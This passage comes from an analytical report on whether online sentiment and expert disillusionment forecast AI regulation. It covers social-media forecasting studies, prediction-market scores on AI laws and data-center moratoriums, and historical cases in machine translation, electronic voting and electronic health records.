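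They also had few years of data from before each law, ranging from three for abortion to 12 for surveillance. Three yearly observations provide only two pairs of consecutive years, too few to estimate three coefficients, so a test on abortion would have to rely on years after the law. Sheshadri (2019) makes an even more modest claim in a dissertation, *Toward a Unified Model of News Influence on Public Interest and Legislation*, which identifies two subjects on which changes in framing foreshadowed substantial legislative activity.

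The timing is uncertain as well. *Framing Matters* dates the first American drone legislation to 2015, while the 2019 paper treats drone legislation as having passed in 2012. Both describe news coverage as foreshadowing the legislation. Coverage of children's online privacy peaked in 1998, the year Congress passed the law, but yearly totals can't separate articles that came before the bill from articles about it.

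Sheshadri and Singh tested a rival explanation, that the parties' own priorities predicted the laws, and found no significant effect. They measured those priorities by counting mentions of each subject in party platforms, which appear every four years, and filled in the years between with straight lines. This is a very weak test, and counting bills introduced or hearings held would have been better. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out reverse causality or other common causes.

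Sheshadri and Singh used Google searches to measure public attention, but they report no test of whether searches predicted laws. They did find that news volume significantly predicted searches on only one subject, drones.

### From public opinion to policy

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies in areas such as health care, education and law enforcement. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

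These findings are compatible. Suppose a state usually adopts a policy only once 65% of its residents support it. Support then strongly predicts which states have the policy, but most states with support between 50% and 65% go against their majority. So the size of a majority may help forecast AI laws, even though knowing that a majority exists does not. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven prominent health and immigration policies, found that states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger.

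Other measures of agreement are only a little higher. Matsusaka (2010) compared policy with majority opinion on 10 high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that they matched 59% of the time, nine percentage points above chance. Matsusaka (2024) examined 4,094 votes by state legislators on 32 laws that citizens could challenge in a referendum, and found that legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. These laws were unusually controversial, so the 66% figure may not apply to a routine AI bill.

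Studies like these mostly compare states or districts, not the timing of opinion and policy. A state whose policy matches majority opinion may have acted within months of a change in opinion or 20 years later. The finding that policy matches opinion in half of cases therefore doesn't mean that a majority has a 50% chance of getting an AI law next year. For a new technology, the chance could be much lower, because states have no AI law until they pass one.

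Governments have also asked the public directly about AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three consultations:

| Country and subject | Open for comment | Responses | Government's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | 510 | Interim response, January 17, 2024 |
| Colombia, roadmap for ethical AI | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | 73 | Final roadmap, February 12, 2024 |
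| United States, AI models that anyone can download | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | 326 | Report to the White House, July 2024 |

Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments really changed policy in response to public comments. Colombia said comments had improved its roadmap, but the final version, published six days after the consultation closed, had the same structure and content as the draft. Australia came closest by creating a temporary expert group, which operated until September 2024, and linking it to requests in the comments.

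The study looked for documented influence, so it could have missed comments that persuaded officials who never said so. It also can't show how governments respond to a large outcry, because few people took part. More than half the respondents in Colombia were academics, and many people probably never heard about the consultation.

Even an influential comment would not have led directly to regulation, since the governments produced a roadmap, a report and an interim response rather than binding rules. The comments are also hard to use as an early warning because they resulted from government interest in AI. In the US, President Biden ordered the consultation in October 2023, almost four months before it opened. The number of comments can be even more misleading if some are fake.

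### How much warning online attention gives

The evidence supports a lead time of days, perhaps up to two weeks, between shifts in online attention and lawmakers' own posts, but none of these studies supports any particular lead time for binding laws.

The reported lead times depend heavily on how the researchers set up their tests. Barberá and colleagues looked back seven days and followed the response for 15, so they could not have found a six-month lead. Sheshadri and Singh found effects over periods of at least a year, but their yearly data could not show a lead of three weeks. Laws often take months or years to pass, and public attention may have faded by then, as in Downs's cycle. Studying that delay would require weekly or monthly data on attention over many years, the dates of many laws, and a count of the surges in attention that no law followed.

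A surge in online attention can come long before a law passes, yet it may add little to a forecast. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance began in June 2013. Members of Congress introduced the USA Freedom Act that October, and it became law in 2015. Someone who noticed the surge in June 2013 had about four months' warning of the bill and about two years' warning of the law, but from October onward a forecaster could follow the bill itself.

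## Forecasts made from online data and how they scored

Researchers usually run lead-lag tests on data they already have. Forecasting is harder because forecasters must commit to a number before anyone knows the outcome. An equation fitted to past data nearly always matches the past better than the future, and the gap tends to grow with more variables and fewer cases. Researchers can check for this gap by holding back some cases and predicting those, or by publishing forecasts and waiting for the outcomes.

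Forecasters call the squared-gap score from the invented example of 50 states the Brier score (lower is better). In that example, a surge of complaints justified raising a forecast from 10% to 25%. If a quarter of the states with a surge do act, the expected scores are

score for saying 10% = 0.25 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.21

score for saying 25% = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

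The higher forecast scores better on average but worse in three cases out of four, because most states with a surge do nothing. In those cases it scores 0.0625, compared with 0.01 for the forecaster who stayed at 10%. It would take about 130 independent surges for the average gain to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, so a few good calls are weak evidence of skill.

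### Film revenue

The best-known success with social media data is about films. Asur and Huberman (2010), in *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, collected 2.89 million tweets about 24 films released between November 2009 and February 2010. They counted the tweets per hour about each film in the week before its release and fitted an equation to its opening-weekend revenue. This single variable gave an adjusted R² of 0.80. (R² is the share of the variation between films that the equation accounts for, and the adjusted version makes an allowance for the number of variables.)

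Using a separate tweet rate for each of the seven days, plus the number of theaters, raised the adjusted R² to 0.973. A similar equation based on prices from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films, reached 0.965. Asur and Huberman concluded that tweets outperformed the market, but the margin is tiny, and they don't report testing the equation on films they hadn't used to fit it. With 24 films, eight columns of random numbers would account for about 35% of the variation on average before the adjustment. The adjustment corrects for that, but it doesn't measure how well the equation would predict films outside the sample.

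Tweet counts can also be a poor guide to an individual film's revenue. *Avatar* drew 89% as many tweets per hour as *Twilight: New Moon* but took in $77 million in its opening weekend, compared with $142 million for *New Moon*. The researchers left out the film *2012* because they couldn't separate tweets about it from tweets about the year. Searches for the AI coding tool Cursor have the same problem because its name is also a common word.

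Sentiment improved the predictions only after a film's release, when people had seen it. For second-weekend revenue, adding the ratio of positive to negative tweets to the average tweet rate raised the adjusted R² from 0.79 to 0.92. *The Blind Side* earned more in its second weekend than its first, as the ratio for the film rose from about 5 to nearly 10. If the same holds for AI, complaints from people who have used a product should be more informative than reactions to its announcement.

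Other film studies had mixed results. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of the field, describes one that combined the number of blog posts with their positive sentiment and reached an R² of only 0.29. In another, the number of theaters alone gave an R² of 0.68, and adding data from social networks raised it to 0.88. Social media's contribution there should be measured from 0.68, since anyone can look up the number of theaters. The review found that studies predicting economic outcomes always benefited from data from outside social media.

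### The 2009 German election

Asur and Huberman suggested that their method could also predict elections. In *Election Forecasts With Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 tweets from before Germany's 2009 federal election and concluded that the number of mentions each party received accurately reflected the result. Across six parties, the share of mentions differed from the share of votes by an average of 1.65 percentage points.

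Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, collected a separate set of tweets from the same period and found an average error of 1.51 points for the same six parties. The average error rose to more than nine points when they added the Pirate Party, a small party with enthusiastic supporters online, which had 34.8% of the mentions but 2.1% of the votes cast for the seven parties. By their figures, giving each party an equal share would have produced an average error of 7.1 points.

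The original six were the parties that won seats, and nobody could know for certain before the vote which parties those would be. Opinion polls could have justified leaving out the Pirates, but as Jungherr and colleagues point out, the method would then have depended on the polls it was supposed to complement.

The result also depended on the dates chosen. Tumasjan and colleagues stopped collecting tweets eight days before the election without explaining why. When Jungherr and colleagues included those eight days, the average error for the six parties rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. A real signal of how people will vote should normally become more accurate as the election approaches.

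### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was designed to use searches to estimate how many Americans were currently seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived two weeks later. To build the system, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with just 1,152 data points to find the best matches. Some of the matches had nothing to do with flu, such as searches about high school basketball, which are also most common in winter. The engineers removed these by hand, but the system still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season.

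Google's engineers revised the system that year, but its estimates were still too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by researchers who had analyzed these errors, attributes the errors at least partly to changes in Google's search engine. For example, Google had begun suggesting related searches, which could increase searches about flu treatments even if no more people were ill. The researchers also criticized the engineers' decision to ignore earlier CDC reports and seasonal patterns.

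They compared three methods on weeks that they had not used to fit their models:

| Method | Average error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC reports and seasonal patterns | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Google's system was less accurate than a forecast based on old official data, but adding it to that forecast cut the error by about a quarter, so the searches did contain useful information.

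### What the successful forecasts have in common

Film revenue and flu are favorable cases for this kind of forecasting. New films open nearly every week and the CDC reports flu figures weekly, so forecasters can find and correct their mistakes quickly. They also forecast at most a few days or weeks ahead. The people who post or search resemble the people whose behavior matters, since moviegoers tweet about films and sick people look up their symptoms.

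The German forecast covered only a few weeks, but federal elections are infrequent and the most active Twitter users were a poor sample of voters. AI laws are even harder to forecast because they are rare, they can take months or years to pass, and most people who complain about AI are not legislators. Short-term AI adoption should be easier, because the Census Bureau publishes new figures every two weeks and many of the people complaining are users. Even so, complaints in 2025 did not predict adoption well.

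### Forecasts of public concern about AI

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made predictions for 2025. One question asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The figure was about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%.

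The forecast was about 1.4 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2. Some forecasters who gave much higher numbers expected concern about jobs and AI safety to make public attention spike. The group also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. The forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals who worried about AI themselves, which may have led them to expect the public to worry too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise, so a second set of scores should follow.

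Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a similar question about January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025). The estimate was 19.3% but had fallen to 11.7% by mid-2026. Even 11.7% would be almost 19 times the figure at the end of 2025. The reasons given for a low number include polls in which few people name technology as a top problem and only 9% name inflation. These forecasters judged public mood from polls of people's priorities rather than from angry posts.

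### Forecasts of AI laws and data-center moratoriums

Several platforms have posted forecasting questions about binding rules. Users enter probabilities on some platforms, while on prediction markets they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The table uses figures from Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025), which also lists related forecasts; RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025); CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026), which shows a market on the exchange Kalshi; and Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*.

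| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 (Metaculus) | 5%, mid-2025 | No | 0.0025 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1%, December 2025 | No | 0.0001 |
| Statewide data-center moratorium in 2026 (Kalshi) | 54%, mid-June 2026 | Yes, if New York's order counts | 0.21 |
| Federal law overriding state AI rules by January 3, 2027 (Manifold) | 24%, March 2026 | Still open | – |

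The first two scores are excellent but weak evidence of skill, because someone who ignored the news and always said 0% would have done even better. The scores also depend on how the questions are worded. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it does not directly regulate AI systems. The act prohibits publishing nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A forecaster who expected Congress to respond to public anger about deepfakes would have been right about that law but wrong on this question.

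In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2025) gave forecasters background on a Senate rule that limits unrelated provisions in such bills. According to Manifold (2025), a site where people bet with play money, the Senate removed the provision on July 1. Manifold's market on the provision resolved to No. Metaculus users gave a similar provision a 0.1% chance, but their question opened only on June 30, so the low number is weak evidence of foresight. Forecasters had an obvious reason to watch Senate procedure in this case, whatever they thought of public opinion.

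On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed what Izaguirre (2026) described as the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers. Kalshi's rules count executive orders, so the signing makes its 54% forecast look more impressive, but that forecast was only slightly better than a coin toss, which would score 0.25. Hardly anyone was trading, so the price could have reflected one person's opinion. CoinRithm showed it rising seven points in a day on ten cents of trading, with only $30 available to trade against.

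Traders also had better information than the public mood. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* announced that both houses of New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium. When CoinRithm recorded the 54%, a separate market was already open on whether Hochul would sign the bill.

The exchange Polymarket had a market on a similar question with different rules. According to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, the market required a bill to become law but accepted one "anywhere in the United States". A county's moratorium might therefore count, while Hochul's executive order apparently would not. The price was 25.5% in March 2026, according to PolyPulse's page of the same name. This price is not comparable with Kalshi's later 54%, because part of the difference may come from the rules.

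Traders don't always expect intense political activity to produce a law. In April 2026, Prediction Hunt's *Odds Any State Enacts Data Center Cost Protection in 2026 Fall to 18%* called the period the most intense for data-center cost legislation in American history. Traders still put the chance that any state would enact cost protections that year at only 18%.

### AI as an election issue

In May 2026, Manifold showed a 49% chance that AI would be a central issue in that year's midterm elections. The argument posted with the question was that the effect on jobs would become AI's biggest political issue. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) had ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, so forecasters could use the poll to argue for either answer.

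Shortly before the vote, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one poll in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and another in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. These polls suggest that AI was not central nationally, although "central" is too vague to score cleanly. Opposition to local data centers was widespread even though few voters made AI a priority.

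Forecasts for the 2028 presidential election can't yet be scored. Manifold traders gave a 60% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2028. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the election, citing AI's unpopularity and growing capabilities, but gives no probability.

### The missing test

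The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many expert predictions about AI, but its main studies focus on other outcomes. The first three rounds of the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covered AI progress, science, and adoption and social impact. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked which policies experts and the public favor. Experts strongly favored targeted help such as retraining workers, while the public also supported broader measures such as a job guarantee. Those preferences are not forecasts of what governments will enact.

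No one appears to have tested a sentiment-based forecast of AI regulation against a simple baseline. Such a test would need a fixed measure of complaints, a list of every state in every period, and a baseline that already includes pending bills. At a hypothetical rate of 12 surges a year, collecting 130 would take about 11 years. If the test also scored the states without a surge, it would need about seven years of data. Researchers could shorten this by counting county and city moratoriums, which are more common than state ones, but the results might not apply to state or federal law.

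## Cases in which professionals' disillusionment came before policy change

The main evidence on whether practitioners' complaints lead to government action is historical. Practitioners publicly criticized machine translation, electronic voting and electronic health records, and American policy later moved toward their position. The changes took from ten months to 16 years, and the government largely gave up on the technology only in the case of machine translation.

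### Machine translation

In the 1950s American intelligence and military agencies wanted quick access to Soviet science, and computers seemed to offer it. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Funding then grew, and Bar-Hillel's *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) estimates that American research on machine translation cost about $1.5 million in 1958 and employed around 100 people. In 1952 probably only one person in the world had worked on it more than half-time.

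Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951. In the autumn of 1958 he visited nearly all the major American machine translation research groups, and on November 13 he told representatives of government and military agencies what he had found. His report for the US Office of Naval Research followed in February 1959. He thought the researchers had solved many problems, but only the easy ones, and that it was unreasonable to aim for fully automatic translation as good as a skilled human's.

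Bar-Hillel (1960) based the argument of *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* on a short passage in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the second meaning at once, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same, because nothing in the text gives the sizes of these objects.

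This was an attack on a widely shared assumption. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum helped launch the field, suggested that a computer could work out the meaning of any word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. A program that took "pen" to mean the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", because of the word "inkstand", would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen".

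Colleagues who heard the argument usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would take more than a universal encyclopedia. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and no one had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do so.

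Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument required only that they sometimes occur, because a translation service that promises human quality then has to pay someone to check its output and is no longer fully automatic.

He also explained why progress looked better than it was. Suppose a program reduces the possible English versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80. The job seems almost finished, but four words may still have three possible translations each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), and those four are the hard ones. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%. He advised building a partnership between machines and human editors, which he thought could soon be commercially practical.

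This complaint was unusually useful because a practitioner named a target the field would miss and explained why, and because it reached the funders.

#### Eight years from warning to report

The agencies did not cut their budgets straight away. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) describes four days of congressional committee hearings held that year. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard warned that smooth English from a machine could lead readers to assume it was correct. Victor Yngve of MIT said that, if pressed for a figure, he would say accuracy could not realistically reach 50% at the time. The agencies still planned to raise their combined spending from $2.1 million that year to $3.2 million the next.

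Readers can work out what they actually spent from the grants and budgets listed in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the report that later ended most of the funding. The table sorts the grants into federal fiscal years, which then ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | National Science Foundation | Central Intelligence Agency | Air Force, Navy and Army | Total |
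|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $2.3 million |
| 1962 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | $2.2 million |
| 1963 | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | $0.9 million | $2.4 million |
| 1964 | $1.7 million | – | $2.4 million | $4.1 million |
| 1965 | $0.5 million | – | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |

Most of the increase planned for 1961 did not happen, which may have been an early effect of the criticism. But total spending then stayed level for two years and jumped in 1964. The fall in 1965 is partly an artifact of timing, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded several large grants in June 1964, the last month of the fiscal year, for work that continued into the next. Spending averaged about $2.8 million a year over 1964 and 1965, more than when Bar-Hillel published the "pen" argument. A forecaster who predicted a quick collapse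 in funding would have been wrong for at least four years.

Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, wrote that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their funding for four or five years. That fits the Air Force, whose spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to less than $0.6 million in 1962, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which stopped paying for Georgetown's project in 1963. The NSF, however, increased its spending each year until 1964.

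Researchers' opinions were shifting over the same period. Bar-Hillel (1962) described the skeptics as a small minority that seemed to be growing. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed the popularity of the original goal on overzealous promoters and wishful thinking by potential users.

In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting for the three agencies that funded the research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that two of its members, Oettinger and David Hays of the RAND Corporation, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Skeptics had already been complaining to the government, and these two were now helping to write the advice it would receive.

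#### What the committee tested

The committee reported its findings in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966). It used measurements to judge whether the machines did a useful job at a reasonable price, and did not rely on Bar-Hillel's philosophical argument.

In one test, people read Russian scientific documents in three English versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and machine output that a person had corrected. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human one.

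| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Correction by hand also removed most of the savings. The Air Force's translation center paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation, excluding overhead and equipment costs, and $33 for work by outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine system took an average of 109 days to process a document.

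The committee also found no shortage of translators for machines to fill. The same office had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding tools to help human translators and basic research on language and computers. Its chairman proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the research.

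Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and didn't justify the cost, but finds several faults in the report. The committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored the needs of international business. It compared experimental systems working on unfamiliar text with the 1954 demonstration, which had used hand-picked sentences. When it had translators correct machine output, eight found the task harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the main text emphasized the negative responses. The report's famous figure of $20 million for ten years of research included money for computer equipment and other work, and Hutchins puts the true amount closer to $12 million or $13 million.

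#### What happened to research and use

Hutchins (2005) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the report virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade. A few projects survived, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. Others had closed before the committee reported, so the report better explains how long the decline in research lasted than why it began. Cutting grants was also not regulation, because no law or rule stopped anyone from building or using a translation program.

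People kept using machine translation. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited machine translations over the two years before Nelson's article. These cost as much as human translations but arrived sooner, and an official there said the scientists were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The Air Force installed a new system, Systran, in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. By April 2026, more than 1 billion people a month were asking Google for help with translation (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

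Optimists and skeptics both made forecasts that failed. The head of Georgetown's project told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years, which was far too optimistic. Bar-Hillel was right about the following decade but wrong that no imaginable program could understand the sentence about the pen, which today's language models handle easily. Expert disillusionment therefore predicted research sponsors' eventual decisions fairly well, but it predicted how many people would use the technology in the long run very poorly.

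### Electronic voting

The disputed 2000 presidential election made punch-card ballots a national embarrassment. In October 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which authorized more than $3 billion to improve elections, including by replacing old voting machines. Many states and counties chose touch-screen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory.

Computer scientists had worried about electronic voting machines for years. Saltman (2003) traces part of the federal voting standards of 1990 to recommendations made in 1988, and credits the idea of a paper record that each voter approves to Rebecca Mercuri, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College. In 2003 the critics gained a specific purchase to oppose, when Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, was about to spend $20 million on touch-screen machines. That January, David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford University,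 and several others testified against the machines before the county's supervisors.

Dill then circulated a petition, reproduced in Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*, asking governments not to buy or use voting machines without a "voter-verifiable audit trail". This is a permanent record that voters can check before casting their ballots and that is hard to alter afterwards. Government Technology's *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks* reported 88 computer scientists and technologists among the early signers. Signers later numbered 5,500, including voting experts and ordinary citizens, according to Stanford Magazine's *Will Every Vote Count*.

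The resolution's argument, that no one could be sure paperless machines had counted votes correctly, didn't depend on proof that someone had stolen an election. A dishonest programmer could make a machine switch a few votes on election day but count correctly during tests. Banks catch errors by keeping records of who made each transaction, but a secret ballot rules out such records for votes. Without paper records, officials who suspected a fault would have nothing reliable to recount.

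Unlike users of most consumer technology, who can see failures such as a garbled translation, voters whose machines have recorded the wrong candidate see nothing unusual. User complaints would probably never have revealed the problem, however many posts a forecaster collected, so the experts' criticism carried information that general public sentiment did not.

#### From a petition to a published fault

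The critics soon had a specific example. In *Analysis of an electronic voting system*, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) examined source code for a voting machine made by Diebold, one of the largest suppliers. They found that the code misused cryptography, let people gain privileges they shouldn't have, and allowed a voter to cast unlimited votes. They judged it far below even minimal security standards for other kinds of software. They had first released the analysis as a technical report on July 23, 2003, six months after Dill's testimony.

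Diebold disputed that the findings applied to machines in use. In MIT Technology Review's *Valid Voting?*, a company spokesman says that the machines sold to Georgia and Maryland ran newer code than the version that had appeared on the web. Outsiders couldn't check this because the newer code was secret, and only a government could insist on seeing it.

Dill already had access to state government. His presentation *Openness & Security* lists him as a member of California's task force on touch-screen voting from February to May 2003. That November, California's secretary of state, Kevin Shelley, announced that touch-screen machines would have to produce paper records by a 2006 deadline. The legislature enacted a similar requirement in 2004.

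The most thorough official test came after Debra Bowen was elected California's secretary of state in 2006. She had run on a platform of skepticism about electronic voting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A vote of confidence*. She commissioned computer scientists from the University of California to examine the state's systems, and they found security vulnerabilities in every system they tested, Government Technology reported.

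The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* sets out the decisions Bowen announced on August 3, 2007. She withdrew approval of systems from Diebold, Sequoia and Hart InterCivic, then immediately reapproved them with conditions. She fully decertified InkaVote Plus, which Los Angeles County used. Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, attributes this to its maker's failure to comply with the review. Bowen acted when she did because state law required decertification at least six months before an election, and California's presidential primary was on February 5, 2008.

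The decertification was therefore less drastic than the word suggests. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* emphasized that counties could use most of the machines in 2008 if vendors added security features. An opinion piece, Capitol Weekly's *Bowen fulfills promises, leads California*, put the number of affected counties at 39, and Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* described officials in many of them rushing to prepare for the primary. But between two-thirds and three-quarters of California's voters had used paper ballots the previous November, so the state already had a working alternative.

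#### Different states, different delays

Nevada used touch-screen voting machines with printers statewide in 2004, and other states soon passed laws requiring paper records. Representative Rush Holt introduced a federal bill in 2003 to require them nationwide, but it never became law. Maryland passed a paper-record law in 2007 but didn't switch to paper ballots statewide until 2016. Georgia kept its paperless machines until 2019, when its legislature voted to replace them.

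Computer scientists' published warning was available to all these governments at the same time, so it can't explain why California acted within a year and Georgia took 16 years. More likely explanations are differences in who held office, how recently a state had bought its machines and whether it could afford new ones. A forecaster who knew only that experts were alarmed would have predicted the direction of policy correctly in most states, but would have missed the date in nearly all of them.

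Whether the technology was adopted depends on how it is defined. Paperless touch-screen voting almost disappeared, but computers still count nearly all American votes, usually by scanning paper ballots. This is roughly what Dill and the other signers had asked for, since their resolution recommended optical scanners as a safe alternative already on sale.

### Electronic health records

Physicians' criticism of electronic health records led to the mildest of the three changes, and use of the technology grew throughout. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of an economic stimulus package. It offered physicians up to $44,000 each through Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, if they made "meaningful use" of approved record systems. From 2015, Medicare reduced its payments to physicians who didn't.

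The subsidies led physicians to buy the systems. The share of office-based physicians using any electronic record rose from 42% in 2008 to 88% in 2021, according to federal surveys. By 2015, 96% of general hospitals had a certified system.

Complaints about electronic records grew with use. *Factors Affecting Physician Professional Satisfaction*, a 2013 RAND study by Friedberg, Chen and colleagues, covered 30 medical practices in six states. Physicians said the systems were hard to use, took up time with data entry and got in the way of talking to patients. But they also liked the idea of electronic records, and few wanted to return to paper. Users again complained without abandoning the technology, here clearly because Medicare penalized physicians who stopped using electronic records.

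*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan et al., 2016) measured the burden through observers who recorded how 57 physicians spent 430 hours. During the office day, the physicians spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work, or nearly two hours on records and desk work for each hour with patients. Some of the desk work would have existed without computers. Direct observation is much better evidence than complaints about lost time, because people can easily exaggerate how much they lose.

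The American Medical Association, the largest physicians' organization, paid for both studies and lobbied for changes. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act required the Department of Health and Human Services to set a goal for reducing the burden of electronic records and to produce a strategy within a year. It also let physicians delegate record-keeping to a scribe, as long as the physician checked and signed the result.

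A Senate committee had approved similar provisions in February 2016, so the observers' study documented a complaint that legislators had already accepted. The study was published that September, three months before Congress acted.

The department published its final strategy in February 2020, more than two years late. The most concrete change came in January 2021, when Medicare simplified its rules for office visits. Physicians had been filling their notes with details of a patient's history and examination partly to justify their fees. Under the new rules, the fee depends on the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time spent.

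The change to the evaluation and management guidelines seems to have helped little at first. *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful change in the length of notes or the time spent in the records during the first months. The physicians' complaints predicted government action, but that action didn't quickly remove the cause of the complaints, and the complaints never predicted lower use of the records.

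### How complaint turned into policy

In each case, the critics could point to a fault that others could check. ALPAC could time readers and compare invoices, Bowen's reviewers could attack the voting machines, and observers could follow a physician with a stopwatch. Much skepticism about AI is harder to check. An agency could test the claim that "this assistant inserts security holes into my code," but not the claim that "AI is making everything worse."

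An official body also had the skill and authority to run the tests, or at least judge them. This was clearest in California, where the state could require vendors to submit their products before selling them. It was least true of health records, where much of the best-known evidence came from studies paid for by the physicians' association. Health records policy was also the weakest of the three, though three cases can't show that one caused the other.

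Finally, governments were already paying for all three technologies, so they could act on their dissatisfaction by ending grants, refusing to approve machines or changing payment rules. Lawmakers did not have to create a new regulator or decide whether private citizens should be free to use a product. If government funding matters in this way, practitioners' complaints should predict policy better for AI that agencies buy or subsidize than for chatbots that people choose for themselves.

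The lead times vary widely, and depend on which warning and which response a historian chooses:

| Warning | Government response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel's briefing, November 1958 | ALPAC's first meeting, April 1964 | 5 years 5 months |
| Bar-Hillel's briefing, November 1958 | ALPAC's report, November 1966 | 8 years |
| Dill's testimony, January 2003 | California's paper requirement, November 2003 | 10 months |
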